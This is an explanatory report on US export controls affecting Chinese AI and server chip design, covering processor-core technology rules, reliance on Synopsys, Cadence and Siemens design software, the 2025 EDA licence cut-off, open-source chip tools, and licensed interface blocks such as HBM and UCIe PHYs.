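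On its plain wording, 3A090 covers a RISC-V central processor with enough matrix capacity, because the category applies to integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units". There is a small doubt because its examples include graphics processors, neural processors and custom chips but not central processors, though the list is not presented as complete. The category would also apply to the same processor with Arm or x86 cores.

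### Controls on the design of a fast core

BIS controls unpublished technical know-how separately from finished chips. Category 3E001 includes technology for developing or producing the processors in 3A090. An American company would generally need a licence to send the Shanghai company an unpublished design for the accelerator's matrix units. The design of an ordinary control core would probably fall outside 3E001, since the accelerator's high TPP doesn't come from that core.

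A different category, 3E002, covers technology for fast processor cores and is older than the AI chip controls. BIS amended it in March 2021 to match changes agreed under the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to *Export Administration Regulations* (2021). Britain is also a Wassenaar member and has a corresponding control, which would help explain why Arm expected the US and British governments to refuse a licence for the cores Alibaba wanted.

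Category 3E002 applies to cores that can work on numbers of at least 32 bits and that meet any of these tests:

- The core produces more than four results per clock tick in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the kind that scientific programs use for numbers with fractions.
- It does more than eight multiply-accumulates per tick on 16-bit fixed-point numbers, which reserve a set number of bits for the fraction. Whole-number arithmetic does not count.
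- It has a vector unit that can do more than two calculations at once on lists of floating-point numbers, with registers that hold at least 32 numbers each.

BIS exempts technology for multimedia extensions, and for cores that are made on a 130-nanometre or older process and have five or fewer layers of metal wiring. As with 3A090, the rule is the same whether the core uses Arm or RISC-V.

These limits apply to a single core on a single clock tick, so neither the number of cores nor the clock speed matters. A chip can therefore be easy to export even when the design of its core is not. The server core in the example does 32 multiplications on 8-bit numbers at once, or 256 bits at a time. That figure alone does not determine whether the design is controlled, because those are whole numbers. But if the same circuits can also work on four 64-bit floating-point numbers, and each multiply-add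 counts as one result, the core produces four results per tick and just avoids the control. With a second set of circuits, it produces eight and falls under 3E002. An American vendor would then need a licence to send the unpublished design to a customer in China, even though the same customer could buy finished processors in 3A991 without one.

3E002 does not cover open-source cores, whatever their speed, if their developers have published the designs without restrictions, because the rules exclude published technology. If an American company improves such a core and keeps the improvements secret, 3E002 could still apply to the improvements. Using a published core also does not exempt the chip that contains it, so the Shanghai company's accelerator would still fall under 3A090.a if it used one as its control core.

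## How far do Chinese designers still need Western design software?

Chinese designers need Western design software at nearly every step for a chip at 7 nanometres or below. On older processes they can do more of the work with Chinese tools, but as of 2025 no Chinese company offered a complete replacement. RISC-V doesn't change this, because electronic design automation (EDA) software handles a RISC-V core like any other circuit. Using RISC-V can even add work, because a company that writes its own core has to find the mistakes itself, while a licensed Arm core arrives already tested.

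### From code to layout

In the earlier example of the Shanghai company's 7-nanometre accelerator, the engineers have described the matrix units in code and want to check that the description is correct before they pay for a layout.

Designers begin with a simulator, a program that runs the described circuit on an ordinary computer. Suppose an engineer has given each running total 24 bits, which can hold whole numbers up to 8,388,607. The largest product of two signed 8-bit numbers is −128 × −128, or 16,384. The circuit can add up 511 of these products, but 512 come to 8,388,608, so the total overflows and becomes a large negative number. Tests that add fewer than 512 products would not reveal the mistake.

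A simulator running at 1,000 clock ticks a second would need more than eleven days to cover one second of work by a 1 GHz chip. For long tests, such as running a whole AI model, companies therefore load the design into an emulator, a cabinet of special hardware that imitates the chip. An emulator running at a million ticks a second would cover the same second of work in about 17 minutes. Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026) report in *EDA Market Primer*, a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that a flagship AI chip needs six to twelve months of continuous emulation. They attribute about 65% of design time to verification, the general name for this testing.

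Synthesis software then turns the description into logic gates. It picks them from a library of standard cells, which are pre-designed gates in several sizes. A larger cell drives a long wire faster but takes more area and power, so the software makes millions of small trade-offs. Poor synthesis can still produce a working chip, but it will be bigger or slower.

Place-and-route software positions each gate and connects the gates with billions of wires. Engineers usually go through dozens of rounds over two or three months because shortening one wire tends to lengthen others.

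The next step is timing sign-off, the check that every signal arrives before the next clock tick. At 1 GHz, a signal has 1,000 picoseconds to get from one register to the next. For example, a path that runs through 40 gates at 20 picoseconds each and loses another 150 in the wires takes 950 picoseconds and passes. If the chip runs hot and the voltage drops a little, each gate might take 22 picoseconds. The path then takes 1,030 picoseconds, and the chip gives wrong answers. Engineers therefore repeat the analysis for many combinations of temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation, called corners. Kundojjala and colleagues count 5 to 7 corners at 28 nanometres and 20 to 30 or more at 3 nanometres.

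Power sign-off software checks for places where a chip's wiring cannot supply enough current. When thousands of multipliers in a matrix unit switch at once, they draw so much current that the voltage around them drops, which slows them down.

Last, physical verification tools check that the layout matches the intended circuit and follows the foundry's design rules, such as the minimum gap between two wires. At 3 nanometres, a foundry has more than 25,000 such rules.

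Kundojjala and colleagues give these market shares for the leading tools:

| Step | Leading tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Synopsys VCS | 45–50% |
| | Cadence Xcelium | 40–45% |
| Emulation | Cadence Palladium | 55–60% |
| | Synopsys ZeBu | 35–40% |
| Synthesis | Synopsys Design Compiler | 84–85% |
| Place and route | Synopsys Fusion Compiler, Cadence Innovus | Mostly these two |
| Timing sign-off | Synopsys PrimeTime | Over 90% |
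| Physical verification | Siemens Calibre | Over 85% |

The three leading vendors' market shares have barely changed in a decade, except that Cadence gained share in place and route between 2015 and 2020. No other company, Chinese or otherwise, holds more than 5% of any core category worldwide.

### Why the foundry has a say

A timing tool's predictions depend on the foundry's process files. The foundry checks that a vendor's software, using those files, produces results that match real silicon. Foundries start this work with electronic design automation (EDA) vendors about two years before a process enters production. They accept a layout only if the customer has used the sign-off and physical verification tools they specify.

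Customers have good reason to comply, because an unproven timing tool would have to be very cheap to justify the risk of a faulty chip. A set of masks for a leading process costs about $40 million. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a second attempt after a fault costs $50–100 million and delays the product by six to twelve months.

Certification is a serious barrier to new vendors. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a CSIS paper (Reinsch and Junusova, 2025), lists the close cooperation between foundries and the big EDA companies among the reasons that start-ups struggle to enter the market. A Chinese vendor needs early process data and a foundry willing to spend its engineers' time on a second set of tools. The Chinese foundry SMIC has an obvious interest in helping, but TSMC and Samsung have much less because their customers already have tools that work. A Chinese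 chip company's choice of software therefore depends partly on which foundry it uses. If TSMC makes its chips, it needs tools that TSMC accepts, however good the Chinese ones are.

Switching tools also means repeating work, because each step depends on the ones before it. If the Shanghai company replaces its synthesis tool halfway through a project, it has to redo place and route, sign-off and physical verification on the new set of gates.

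### What the Chinese tools can do

Empyrean, the largest Chinese EDA company, says its tools support designs down to 7 nanometres. Huawei has written its own design software since the United States restricted its access, and says the software can be used to design chips at 14 nanometres and above. Both claims come from the companies themselves, and a vendor can truthfully say it supports 7 nanometres when only some of its tools do.

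A 2023 Chinese industry report cited by Reinsch and Junusova found that domestic tools covered about 70% of EDA categories but did not yet form a complete chain. But a company with only seven of the ten tools it needs can't finish a chip, and a category may count as covered even if the Chinese product works only on older processes. Reinsch and Junusova judge that in 2025 Chinese tools were still far from matching the full American range, especially for 5- and 3-nanometre designs.

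Simulators and emulators look easier to replace than some other design tools, because they work mainly from the written description of the chip and a designer can change supplier without asking the foundry. The obstacle is scale, since a 7-nanometre chip needs 10 to 50 times as much verification computing as a 28-nanometre chip with a similar number of gates. In synthesis and in place and route, a somewhat worse Chinese tool may be acceptable at 28 nanometres, where the drawback is a larger die. At 7 nanometres, the router must also handle multi-patterning. The foundry prints one dense layer of wires in several passes, so the software must divide the wires between masks. Sign-off and physical verification are probably the hardest to replace at advanced nodes, because they involve the most corners and rules and also need the foundry's approval.

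Chinese vendors also have far less money and far fewer people. They spend about $270 million a year on research and development, compared with $4.6 billion for the industry worldwide, and employ about 4,500 of the industry's 43,000 specialists. More than half of the world's 140 or so EDA companies are Chinese, but only seven of those have more than 200 employees. Empyrean itself has compared replacing Synopsys and Cadence to asking carmakers to build rockets. Experts cited by Reinsch and Junusova thought China was unlikely to have leading tools for at least another decade.

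Vendors from other countries don't offer a full replacement for American design software. A 2023 survey found that Chinese designers used software from 63 companies, of which 37 were Chinese and 14 American. The rest came from countries such as Germany, India, France and Japan, and mostly sold tools for particular steps. Siemens is German, but its chip design software business is based in the United States.

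### Market shares

Kundojjala and colleagues put the worldwide market for EDA and licensed circuit blocks at about $18 billion in 2025. Synopsys took in $8 billion (about 44%) and Cadence $5.3 billion (29%). They estimate that Siemens took in $2.2–2.5 billion (12–14%).

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens hold somewhat less of the Chinese market than they used to. ICwise, a Shanghai consultancy, put their combined share at about 80% in 2023, down from 90% in 2021. MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025) put it at "more than 70 percent" by July 2025. Chinese vendors' share rose from about 6% in 2018 to 12.5% in 2022, and Empyrean alone had 6% in 2024. These estimates all point to a decline in the three companies' share, but its size is uncertain because the methods differ.

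Total sales also reveal little about AI chips, because they include design software for everything from circuit boards to simple controllers. A Chinese vendor can gain a good deal of market share in those products without its software being used for a single 7-nanometre design.

### Controls up to 2024

The United States has used its dominance of electronic design automation (EDA) software to hold back other countries' chip industries for about thirty years, according to ChinaTalk's *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls*. Kleinhans (2022) finds that EDA is an ideal chokepoint for a government to use because the rest of the chip industry can't do without it, very few companies supply it, and newcomers can hardly enter the market.

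Huawei lost normal access to American design software after the US put it on the Entity List in 2019. But it had bought many ten-year licences that support designs down to 7 nanometres, and it could keep using them without updates or technical help. If Huawei bought the last of them before the listing, they will all expire by 2029. The lack of updates matters sooner, because Huawei cannot use the software for the final checks on a chip for a new manufacturing process without that process's files.

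In August 2022 BIS extended licence requirements to a much larger group of customers, but only for EDA software used to design chips with gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors, the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on all sides. Foundries use them at the most advanced nodes, around 3 nanometres and below. The control, which the United States had agreed with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, applied to about 150 countries, including China. The EDA companies complained that BIS had not made clear which software counted as "specially designed" for such transistors, and responded by selling versions without the gate-all-around features. The control does not affect the Shanghai company's accelerator because it uses an older type of transistor.

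BIS tightened the limits on listed companies in October 2022, again including their access to EDA. Cadence, an EDA vendor, had already broken such limits. Employees of its Chinese subsidiary knowingly supplied a listed military university, the National University of Defense Technology, whose supercomputers support China's nuclear weapons programme. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025) says that Cadence and its subsidiary exported EDA tools, or caused others to, at least 59 times up to September 2020. They dealt with a customer called CSCC until Cadence ended the relationship because of CSCC's association with the university. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and to pay more than $140 million in all, including a $95 million administrative penalty from BIS.

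In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to software for designing advanced packages that join several dies, and to software for simulating manufacturing processes. Reinsch and Junusova report that a vendor needs a licence if it knows the customer will use these tools for advanced chip design in China. AI companies need the packaging software if they split a large design across several dies. BIS also put Empyrean, China's leading EDA company, on the Entity List, which restricted its access to American technology. The state-owned China Electronics Corporation then took control of Empyrean.

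### Six weeks in 2025

Until late May 2025, an ordinary Chinese company could still buy most American design software. BIS then suddenly began requiring a licence for nearly all of it.

BIS did this by writing to the three vendors. According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025), BIS's letter to Cadence, dated 23 May, required a licence for EDA software and technology in categories 3D991 and 3E991 whenever a party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military user elsewhere. These categories are the software and technology counterparts of 3A991, the lightly controlled category for ordinary processors, so most Chinese customers had not needed a licence before. BIS cited an unacceptable risk that the products would be put to military use. Export lawyers call this kind of letter an "is-informed" letter. BIS can use one to impose a licence requirement on a single company without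 publishing a rule or asking for comments.

Caixin Global (2025) reported that the vendors suspended sales and access to their technology in China. They also stopped technical support. Synopsys (2025) received its letter on 29 May and withdrew its financial guidance the same day, because it could not yet say how much business it would lose.

Designers could presumably keep running installed software while their licence keys were valid, because the letters restricted new exports. Huawei had worked this way for years. But customers could not get new keys, updates or help with faults. Most EDA licences now last for a fixed period, and a customer who stops paying loses access. A company whose keys expired the following spring could have worked through a six-week ban with some inconvenience, but it could not have finished a two-year project under a permanent ban.

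In a September earnings call, Synopsys (2025) said the restriction was still affecting Chinese customers' behaviour after it ended. Its chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, said customers were wondering whether to sign multi-year contracts and whether they could finish a chip if they started one.

The effect on revenue is harder to isolate. In the quarter to July 2025, Synopsys's revenue rose 14% to $1.74 billion, but revenue from the IP blocks that it sells alongside its software fell 8% to $428 million. Ghazi blamed the fall on the restrictions in China, trouble at a large foundry customer, and Synopsys's own decisions about what to develop. Over the full financial year to October, Synopsys's revenue in China fell 18%, from $990 million to $814 million, while its worldwide revenue grew 15%, according to edgar.tools' *Segment Disclosure*. Business in China had been weak before the letters arrived,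 so the ban caused only part of the drop. But the underlying decline may have been larger than 18%, because the 2025 figures include sales from Ansys, a simulation software company that Synopsys bought that July.

The restrictions ended because of a trade bargain. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) explains them as retaliation for China's slow approval of exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic parts. Washington thought the delays violated the spirit of the two countries' Geneva trade truce. Talks in London in June did not immediately end the restrictions. On 27 June China's commerce ministry described an agreement under which China would review and approve export applications and the United States would cancel restrictions.

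BIS withdrew the requirement on 2 July. Cadence said it was restoring its customers' access (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Siemens said it had restored full access and resumed sales and support by the next day (Hemmelgarn, *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*, 2025). A manager at a Shanghai chip company told Ning that a foreign supplier had sent word of the change (*Chinese Chipmakers See Relief as US Lifts EDA Tool Curbs*, 2025).

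BIS had justified the letters by citing the risk of military use. That risk can hardly have disappeared in the six weeks before it withdrew them, which suggests that the withdrawal was a trade concession. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) also presents it as part of a deal in which both sides eased restrictions. Designers in China therefore have to allow for another cut-off during a future dispute, perhaps one unrelated to chips. It is a separate question whether this risk pushes Chinese companies towards domestic tools faster than the controls slow them down.

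### Since the ban

The next threat was BIS's September 2025 rule on affiliates of listed firms, which is now suspended. Suppose a listed technology group owns half of the Shanghai company, which is not itself on the list. At present, an American vendor can generally renew the company's EDA keys without a licence. If the rule returned, the vendor would need a licence for anything the group itself could not buy freely. It would also have to find out who owns each of its Chinese customers, sometimes through several layers of holding companies.

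BIS first suspended the rule for a year, then extended the suspension by only two months, until 10 January 2027. It says it will consider the comments it has received on the rule in future rulemaking, but it has not said whether it will extend the suspension again. A Chinese company with a listed shareholder therefore has a reason to renew its licences before January.

*US Extends AI Export Controls to Chip Design Software* (Hart, 2026), published in September on the small news site Auton AI News, reported that Washington had just expanded its controls to chip-design tools. Hart cites no rule, agency notice or other document, and BIS does not appear to have published a matching one. The summary of the AI chip rule that BIS issued in November mentions no new licence requirement for chip-design tools, and Morrison Foerster does not list one among the main changes.

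This does not quite disprove the report, since BIS could have sent private letters, as it did in 2025. But the vendors disclosed the 2025 letters within days, and there is no sign that they disclosed any in 2026. Synopsys was talking about new business in China three weeks after Hart's article. The report is probably wrong or a confused account of older controls.

On 30 September 2026 Synopsys (2026) announced an agreement with OpenAI to build GPT-Synopsys, a specialised model for chip design. Its chief product management officer, Ravi Subramanian, then told Nikkei Asia that Synopsys had begun to explore partnerships with Chinese AI labs to create similar tools for China, according to a summary in IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026). Subramanian said that companies now need to complete a chip design in less than a year.

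If the partnerships go ahead, Chinese designers could get an assistant, built on a Chinese model, that would choose settings and run the design software for them. Synopsys's software would still do the synthesis and sign-off, so BIS would be as able to interrupt their work as it was in May 2025. The arrangement might also make them more reluctant to leave Synopsys.

### A chip from open-source tools

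Open-source EDA software is harder for a government to withhold. Its developers publish it for anyone to use, so the exclusion that keeps the RISC-V specification outside the EAR generally covers the software too.

The most ambitious published result with open-source design tools is Basilisk, a RISC-V chip from ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna. Sauter, Benz and colleagues describe it in *Basilisk* (2025) as the largest chip yet made entirely with open-source designs, tools and process files. It has a 64-bit core that can run Linux, a memory controller, USB ports and a video output on a 34 mm² die. The German research institute IHP manufactured it on a 130-nanometre process. The chip runs at 62 MHz at its normal voltage and at up to 102 MHz at a higher one.

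The researchers first had to improve the tools. Yosys, the open synthesis program, had trouble with the modern hardware description language that industrial designs use. The code was usually translated into an older, simpler language first, which made it longer and obscured the designer's intentions, making it harder to optimise. The researchers wrote a new front end that reads the modern language directly, and they improved the optimisation. These changes reduced the area of the logic gates from the equivalent of 1.8 million simple gates to 1.1 million, raised the predicted clock speed from 33 to 77 MHz, and shortened synthesis from 5.4 hours to 1.7. They then tuned OpenROAD, the open place-and-route software, which reduced the die area from 39 to 34 mm².

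To allow for the old manufacturing process, Sauter and colleagues express the clock period as a number of gates in a row. Basilisk, laid out with open tools, comes to 51, against 46 for a related chip laid out with commercial tools. By that measure, Basilisk is only about a tenth slower. This is one comparison of two chips that were not identical, but it suggests that open tools can produce respectable results for a small design on an old process.

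Basilisk is much smaller and simpler than an AI chip. It contains the equivalent of 2.7 million simple gates, or roughly 11 million transistors at four per gate. A modern flagship chip has 50 to 200 billion transistors, about 5,000 to 18,000 times as many. Basilisk exchanges data with its memory at up to 124 megabytes per second, while a single stack of high-bandwidth memory can deliver 800 gigabytes per second. Its designers also used a fully digital memory interface, which avoided the fast analogue circuits that an AI chip needs at its edges.

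The process files are a bigger obstacle than the software's present limits. Foundries keep their 7-nanometre files confidential and prepare them for the commercial tools. Even if someone adapted OpenROAD to a 7-nanometre process, the foundry would still expect the sign-off checks to be run in software it had certified. The Shanghai company could use open tools to test its control core or to compare early versions of its matrix units, but it would still need tools from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens to have the finished accelerator made at 7 nanometres.

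## Which circuit blocks must be licensed besides the processor core?

A fast server or AI chip needs PHYs, the circuits that send and receive signals at the edge of the die, and most designers license them. The chip also needs standard cells and on-chip memory made for its foundry's process. A company can design all of these itself, as some of the largest do, but it then needs analogue specialists and must pay for test chips. Open-source designs exist for most of the digital blocks, but not for PHYs at the speeds that AI chips use. Chinese vendors advertise nearly every block, often at speeds close to the world's best, but they seldom say that these work at a Chinese foundry.

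### The blocks in a server or AI chip

| Block | What it does | Open design? | Sellers include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor core | Runs programs | Yes | SiFive, Andes |
| On-chip network | Carries data between cores, memory and the chip's edge | Yes | Arteris |
| Memory controller | Decides the order of reads and writes | Simple ones | Synopsys, Cadence |
| Memory PHY | Exchanges signals with ordinary memory (DDR) | Slow ones | Synopsys, Cadence |
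| Serial-link PHY | Connects to other chips, by PCIe or a network | Not at current speeds | Synopsys, Cadence, Alphawave |
| Die-to-die PHY | Connects dies in one package | Slow ones | Alphawave, GUC |
| HBM controller and PHY | Exchanges data with high-bandwidth memory | Not for the PHY | Rambus, GUC |
| On-chip memory | Holds data beside the circuits that use it | For old processes | Arm, Synopsys |
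| Standard cells | Supply the logic gates | For old processes | Arm, Synopsys |

A server processor needs DDR and PCIe interfaces. An AI accelerator usually needs an HBM interface as well, and die-to-die links if the designer splits it across several dies. Reinsch and Junusova estimate that ready-made blocks, bought in or reused from a company's earlier designs, fill 50–80% of a modern system-on-chip.

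*Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (Scheffler, Benz and colleagues, 2025) describes Occamy, a research chip from ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna that still relied on outside companies for some of its circuit blocks. It has 432 RISC-V cores on two 12-nanometre dies, each with its own stack of HBM2E, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. The team published the code for the cores and the on-chip network and designed its own link between the dies. The HBM controller and physical interface (PHY), which take up a quarter of each die, came from Rambus, an American company. The standard cells came from Arm, so a RISC-V chip can still depend on Arm for its logic gates.

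Fewer than 25 people designed the compute die in under 15 months, according to *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy for Next-Generation Heterogeneous Mixed-Criticality Systems* (2026). They could hardly have done so while also developing an HBM interface.

Occamy's in-house die-to-die link is entirely digital, which made it easier to design but slow. It uses about 300 data lanes in each direction to carry 64 gigabits per second, while a commercial PHY can carry 24 or 32 gigabits per second on a single lane. Sauter and colleagues put the speed of the link between Basilisk, the fully open chip described earlier, and other chips at 62 megabits per second, about a thousandth of Occamy's.

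The digital part of an open design can do much better. Scheffler and colleagues have also sketched a 7-nanometre successor, which nobody has built. They estimate it would deliver 19% more computing power per square millimetre than Nvidia's B200, after adjusting for the B200's newer process. They took the area of the HBM interface from the B200. They think PHYs may be the biggest obstacle to making such chips fully open.

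Companies also license blocks that have free alternatives. SemiDrive, a Chinese maker of car chips, licensed an on-chip network from the American company Arteris in 2019 and extended the licence in 2025, according to the trade site Design & Reuse. Such networks are digital, and open ones exist, so SemiDrive was presumably paying for support and for a product that other customers had already tried. Losing Arteris would cause delay and extra work, but SemiDrive could replace the network.

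### Why a PHY is harder to replace than a core

A logic gate running at 0.8 volts only has to distinguish a 1 from a 0, so it can tolerate a signal that is off by a couple of hundred millivolts. A fast PHY has far smaller margins.

Serial links in AI data centres commonly send 112 gigabits per second over one pair of wires. The transmitter uses four voltage levels, so each pulse carries two bits. It sends 56 billion pulses a second, each lasting about 18 picoseconds. A signal on a circuit board travels less than 3 millimetres in that time, so a 30-centimetre wire holds more than 100 pulses at once, and they blur into one another. If the signal has shrunk to 90 millivolts by the far end, the four levels are 30 millivolts apart, and an error of just over 15 millivolts makes one level look like the next. The receiver has to amplify the signal, undo the blurring and recover the timing of each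 pulse from the signal itself.

An HBM PHY's wires are only a few millimetres long, but synchronising their signals is difficult because there are so many of them. HBM3E has 1,024 for data alone.

These circuits depend on details that digital designers can mostly ignore, such as exactly how strongly a transistor amplifies and how much noise it adds. Engineers choose the size and position of each transistor to suit one process. If the transistors in another process are 10% weaker, synthesis software can often compensate in a core by picking larger gates, or the company can accept a lower clock speed. In a PHY, an amplifier may stop working properly, and engineers then have to redesign the circuit, because the company can't slow the link down if the device at the other end expects a standard speed.

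Vendors therefore sell the analogue part of a PHY as "hard" IP, a finished layout for a particular process. Processor cores more often come as "soft" IP, code that the customer can synthesise for any process. Some products combine the two. Alphawave's PCIe PHY, for example, has a hard layer for electrical signals and a soft layer for encoding data, according to Siemens' *Chiplet IP on TSMC 3DFabric*. Product names often include the process. Synopsys' *Industry's Broadest IP Portfolio for TSMC N3E Achieves First-Pass Silicon Success* lists a DDR5 PHY for TSMC's N3E process that runs at up to 8,400 megabits per second per pin.

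These blocks are also harder to test than the core. A company can run its core on an emulator for months before it pays for masks, but an emulator only imitates logic and can't show whether a receiver will work despite real electrical noise. Analogue simulation helps, but vendors still have to make a test chip and measure it at different temperatures and voltages, and with memory from different manufacturers. They call a block "silicon-proven" once it has worked in a manufactured chip. A block proven on one foundry's process has to be proven again on another's. Customers insist on this proof because a chip with a faulty HBM PHY can't reach its memory.

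### An open standard is not a circuit

PHYs follow published standards, similar to the RISC-V specification. JEDEC, an industry association, sets the standards for HBM and DDR memory. A consortium of chip companies wrote UCIe, a standard for links between dies. It defines the data rates, the arrangement of the connections and how two dies set up their link, so that dies from different companies can work together. Engineers who follow the standard still have to design the circuit themselves.

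Two Chinese products built to the UCIe 1.1 standard differ in speed. VeriSilicon's *UCIe SP* describes a PHY that reaches 24 gigabits per second per lane, while a product in an exhibition listing by EE Times China reaches 32.

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to an American company's secret layout for a PHY (the physical-layer circuit of an interface), but not to the freely published text of a standard. In the same way, they apply to an unpublished processor core but not to the RISC-V specification.

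### Who sells interface blocks

The market research firm IPnest puts worldwide sales of interface IP, which includes PHYs and their controllers, at $2.365 billion in 2024, up 23.5% from 2023. Esteve (2025), in *AI Booming is Fueling Interface IP 23.5% YoY Growth*, gives two American companies about 70% of the market, with more than 55% for Synopsys and about 15% for Cadence. Alphawave has about another 15%, which leaves roughly 15% for all other vendors, including the Chinese ones.

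Interface IP grew from 18% of all IP sales in 2017 to 28% in 2023, and Esteve expects it to reach 38% by 2029 because AI systems need ever faster connections. Processor IP, the part that RISC-V can replace, would fall from 47% in 2023 to 41% in 2029. If Esteve is right, a free instruction set will save money on a shrinking share of what chip companies spend on IP.

The latest total is $2.5 billion for 2025, according to Esteve, who is quoted in *SemiWiki Acquires IPnest!* (Nenni, 2026). The figure is rounded, but it suggests that growth slowed sharply, to about 6%.

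The whole IP market is slightly less concentrated than interface IP. Arm, Synopsys, Cadence and Alphawave took 75% of the $8.5 billion total in 2024, according to Design & Reuse's *Design IP Market Increased by All-time-high* (2025). VeriSilicon, the highest-ranked Chinese company, had 3%, or $133.6 million, in 2022, according to figures Reinsch and Junusova cite. Much of that revenue came from graphics and other processors, so its share of interface IP may be smaller. These figures are worldwide, and Chinese vendors probably have a larger share of the market in China.

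### What Chinese suppliers document

Chinese companies have used RISC-V cores in commercial chips for several years. One such chip is Sophon's SG2042, a server processor that Scheffler and colleagues consider comparable to Occamy in peak performance. The evidence on the other blocks comes mostly from vendors' own product pages and trade-press interviews.

| Block | Supplier | Speed per pin or lane | Process named |
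|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | Innosilicon | 10 Gb/s | None |
| HBM3E | Innosilicon | 8.4 Gb/s | None |
| HBM3E | AkroStar | 7.2 Gb/s | None |
| HBM2E | Innosilicon | Not given | SMIC, node not given |
| LPDDR6 | Innosilicon | 14.4 Gb/s | TSMC N6 and N3 |
| Serial link | AkroStar | 112 Gb/s | None |
| UCIe | AkroStar | 32 Gb/s | None |
| UCIe | VeriSilicon | 24 Gb/s | None |

Innosilicon has the widest documented range. Its page *HBM4/3E Combo PHY & Controller* shows a trace of an HBM3E signal at 8.4 gigabits per second, labelled as coming from a measuring circuit on the die, which suggests that the company has a working chip. At that speed, HBM3E's 1,024 data lines carry about 1,075 gigabytes per second. The page also shows an HBM4 signal at 10 gigabits per second, but it is unclear whether this comes from a chip or a simulation. HBM4 has twice as many data lines, so at that speed it would carry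 2,560 gigabytes per second.

Innosilicon says its blocks are silicon-proven at TSMC on processes from 28 down to 3 nanometres, according to Design & Reuse. Its serial links include PCIe 6.0 and a 112-gigabit design. By January 2026, it had delivered its block for LPDDR6, a low-power type of memory, to a first customer (Campbell, 2026, *Innosilicon ships 14.4 Gbps LPDDR6 IP to its first customers*). It also makes its own die-to-die link, which it says is in mass production.

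There is much less evidence for Chinese foundries. Design & Reuse's *Innosilicon Technology Ltd IP Catalog* lists SMIC among six foundries that the company covers, "from 55nm to 3nm", but this doesn't show that every block exists for every foundry. The only HBM product explicitly for SMIC, listed in Design & Reuse's *HBM2E/2 Combo PHY&Controller_SMIC*, supports memory two generations older than HBM3E. Innosilicon may have newer SMIC blocks that it doesn't advertise.

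AkroStar says it offers fully domestic high-speed interfaces on advanced processes. It also sells standard cells and software that generates on-chip memory, which few other Chinese interface vendors seem to advertise. Its figures come from an interview on the Chinese chip news site Laoyaoba with a company representative, Zeng Keqiang, who named no foundry and gave no test results. GMT8 Press reports that VeriSilicon has done design projects on processes as advanced as 4 nanometres. That is good evidence of its design skills, but it doesn't show that its UCIe PHY works at 4 nanometres or on any Chinese process.

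The best PHYs elsewhere are faster. Taiwan's GUC has an HBM4 PHY for TSMC's 3-nanometre process that runs at 12 gigabits per second per pin, according to Design & Reuse, compared with 10 for Innosilicon's. Design & Reuse also reported that by February 2026 GUC had sent a 64-gigabit UCIe PHY for manufacture, twice as fast as AkroStar's, but still had to test it in silicon. On these figures, Chinese vendors are perhaps a generation behind in die-to-die links and closer in HBM. A Chinese company that can use TSMC therefore has a real choice of Chinese PHYs, but there is far less evidence of such a choice for a company that has to use SMIC.

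### Moving a design from TSMC to SMIC

If TSMC can no longer make the Shanghai company's 7-nanometre accelerator, the company could move to SMIC, which has a process of the same class. The instruction set and nearly all of the code for the control core and matrix units would stay the same, but everything below the code would change.

The company first needs SMIC's standard cells and must resynthesise the design with them. It then generates new on-chip memories, which will differ in size and speed from TSMC's, so the engineers may have to rearrange the die around them. Then they repeat place and route, timing sign-off and physical verification with SMIC's process files.

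The company can't convert the PHYs in this way. If the original vendor has an equivalent for SMIC's process, the company can license it, probably for a further fee. If not, it can pay the vendor to port the PHY, buy one from another vendor or design its own. To port the PHY, the vendor must redesign the analogue circuits, make a test chip and measure it, which could easily take a year or more. The vendor also needs SMIC's confidential process files and enough likely customers to justify the work.

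The controllers are easier to keep because they are digital. Many controllers and PHYs connect through a common interface called DFI, which Innosilicon's HBM block also follows. The company may therefore be able to combine its old controller with a new PHY, although it has to test the pair again.

Vendors rarely publish their prices, but an American enforcement case allows a rough estimate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* (2025) lists seven transactions, worth $10.8 million in all, in which Cadence's Chinese subsidiary supplied or tried to supply IP. The average is about $1.5 million per transaction, although the order doesn't name the blocks and one transaction may have included several. An accelerator with HBM, PCIe and die-to-die links might therefore need several million dollars' worth of new licences, which is far less than it would cost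 to fix a faulty chip and manufacture it again.

The company may also have to accept a slower block. Suppose its TSMC version used one stack of HBM3E at 1,075 gigabytes per second, but the only proven PHY it can find for SMIC supports HBM2E. Occamy's HBM2E stacks deliver about 410 gigabytes per second each. Suppose also that a language model's weights take up 14 gigabytes, and the chip reads them all once for each token (a word or part of a word) it generates for a single user. The change of memory then lowers the upper limit from about 77 tokens per second to 29, although the chip's TPP stays the same.

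Chip designers can reduce the work by putting the difficult PHYs on a separate die. EE Times China lists such a product, the ML100, which combines a complete HBM3 interface with 16 UCIe links. The HBM3 interface in the same listing is for a 12-nanometre process and runs at 6.4 gigabits per second per pin, or about 819 gigabytes per second in total. At full speed, the UCIe links could carry 1,024 gigabytes per second each way, enough to pass all the HBM3 traffic to a processor. The processor die would then need a UCIe PHY but no HBM PHY, so its designer would have one fewer analogue block to port.

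The extra hop between the two dies uses power. VeriSilicon quotes less than 1.2 picojoules per bit for its own UCIe PHY at 16 gigabits per second. At that energy per bit, the full memory traffic would use up to 8 watts, which is small for an AI accelerator. The bigger drawback is that the company now depends on advanced packaging to join the dies.

### How US controls treat these blocks

BIS classifies a licensed circuit design as technology, much as it does an unpublished core. In the Cadence case, it put the IP in 3E991, a lightly controlled category, so an ordinary Chinese company can usually license such a block without BIS's permission. The 2025 cut-off was an exception. Cadence needed permission because its customer, CSCC, was an alias of the listed military university.

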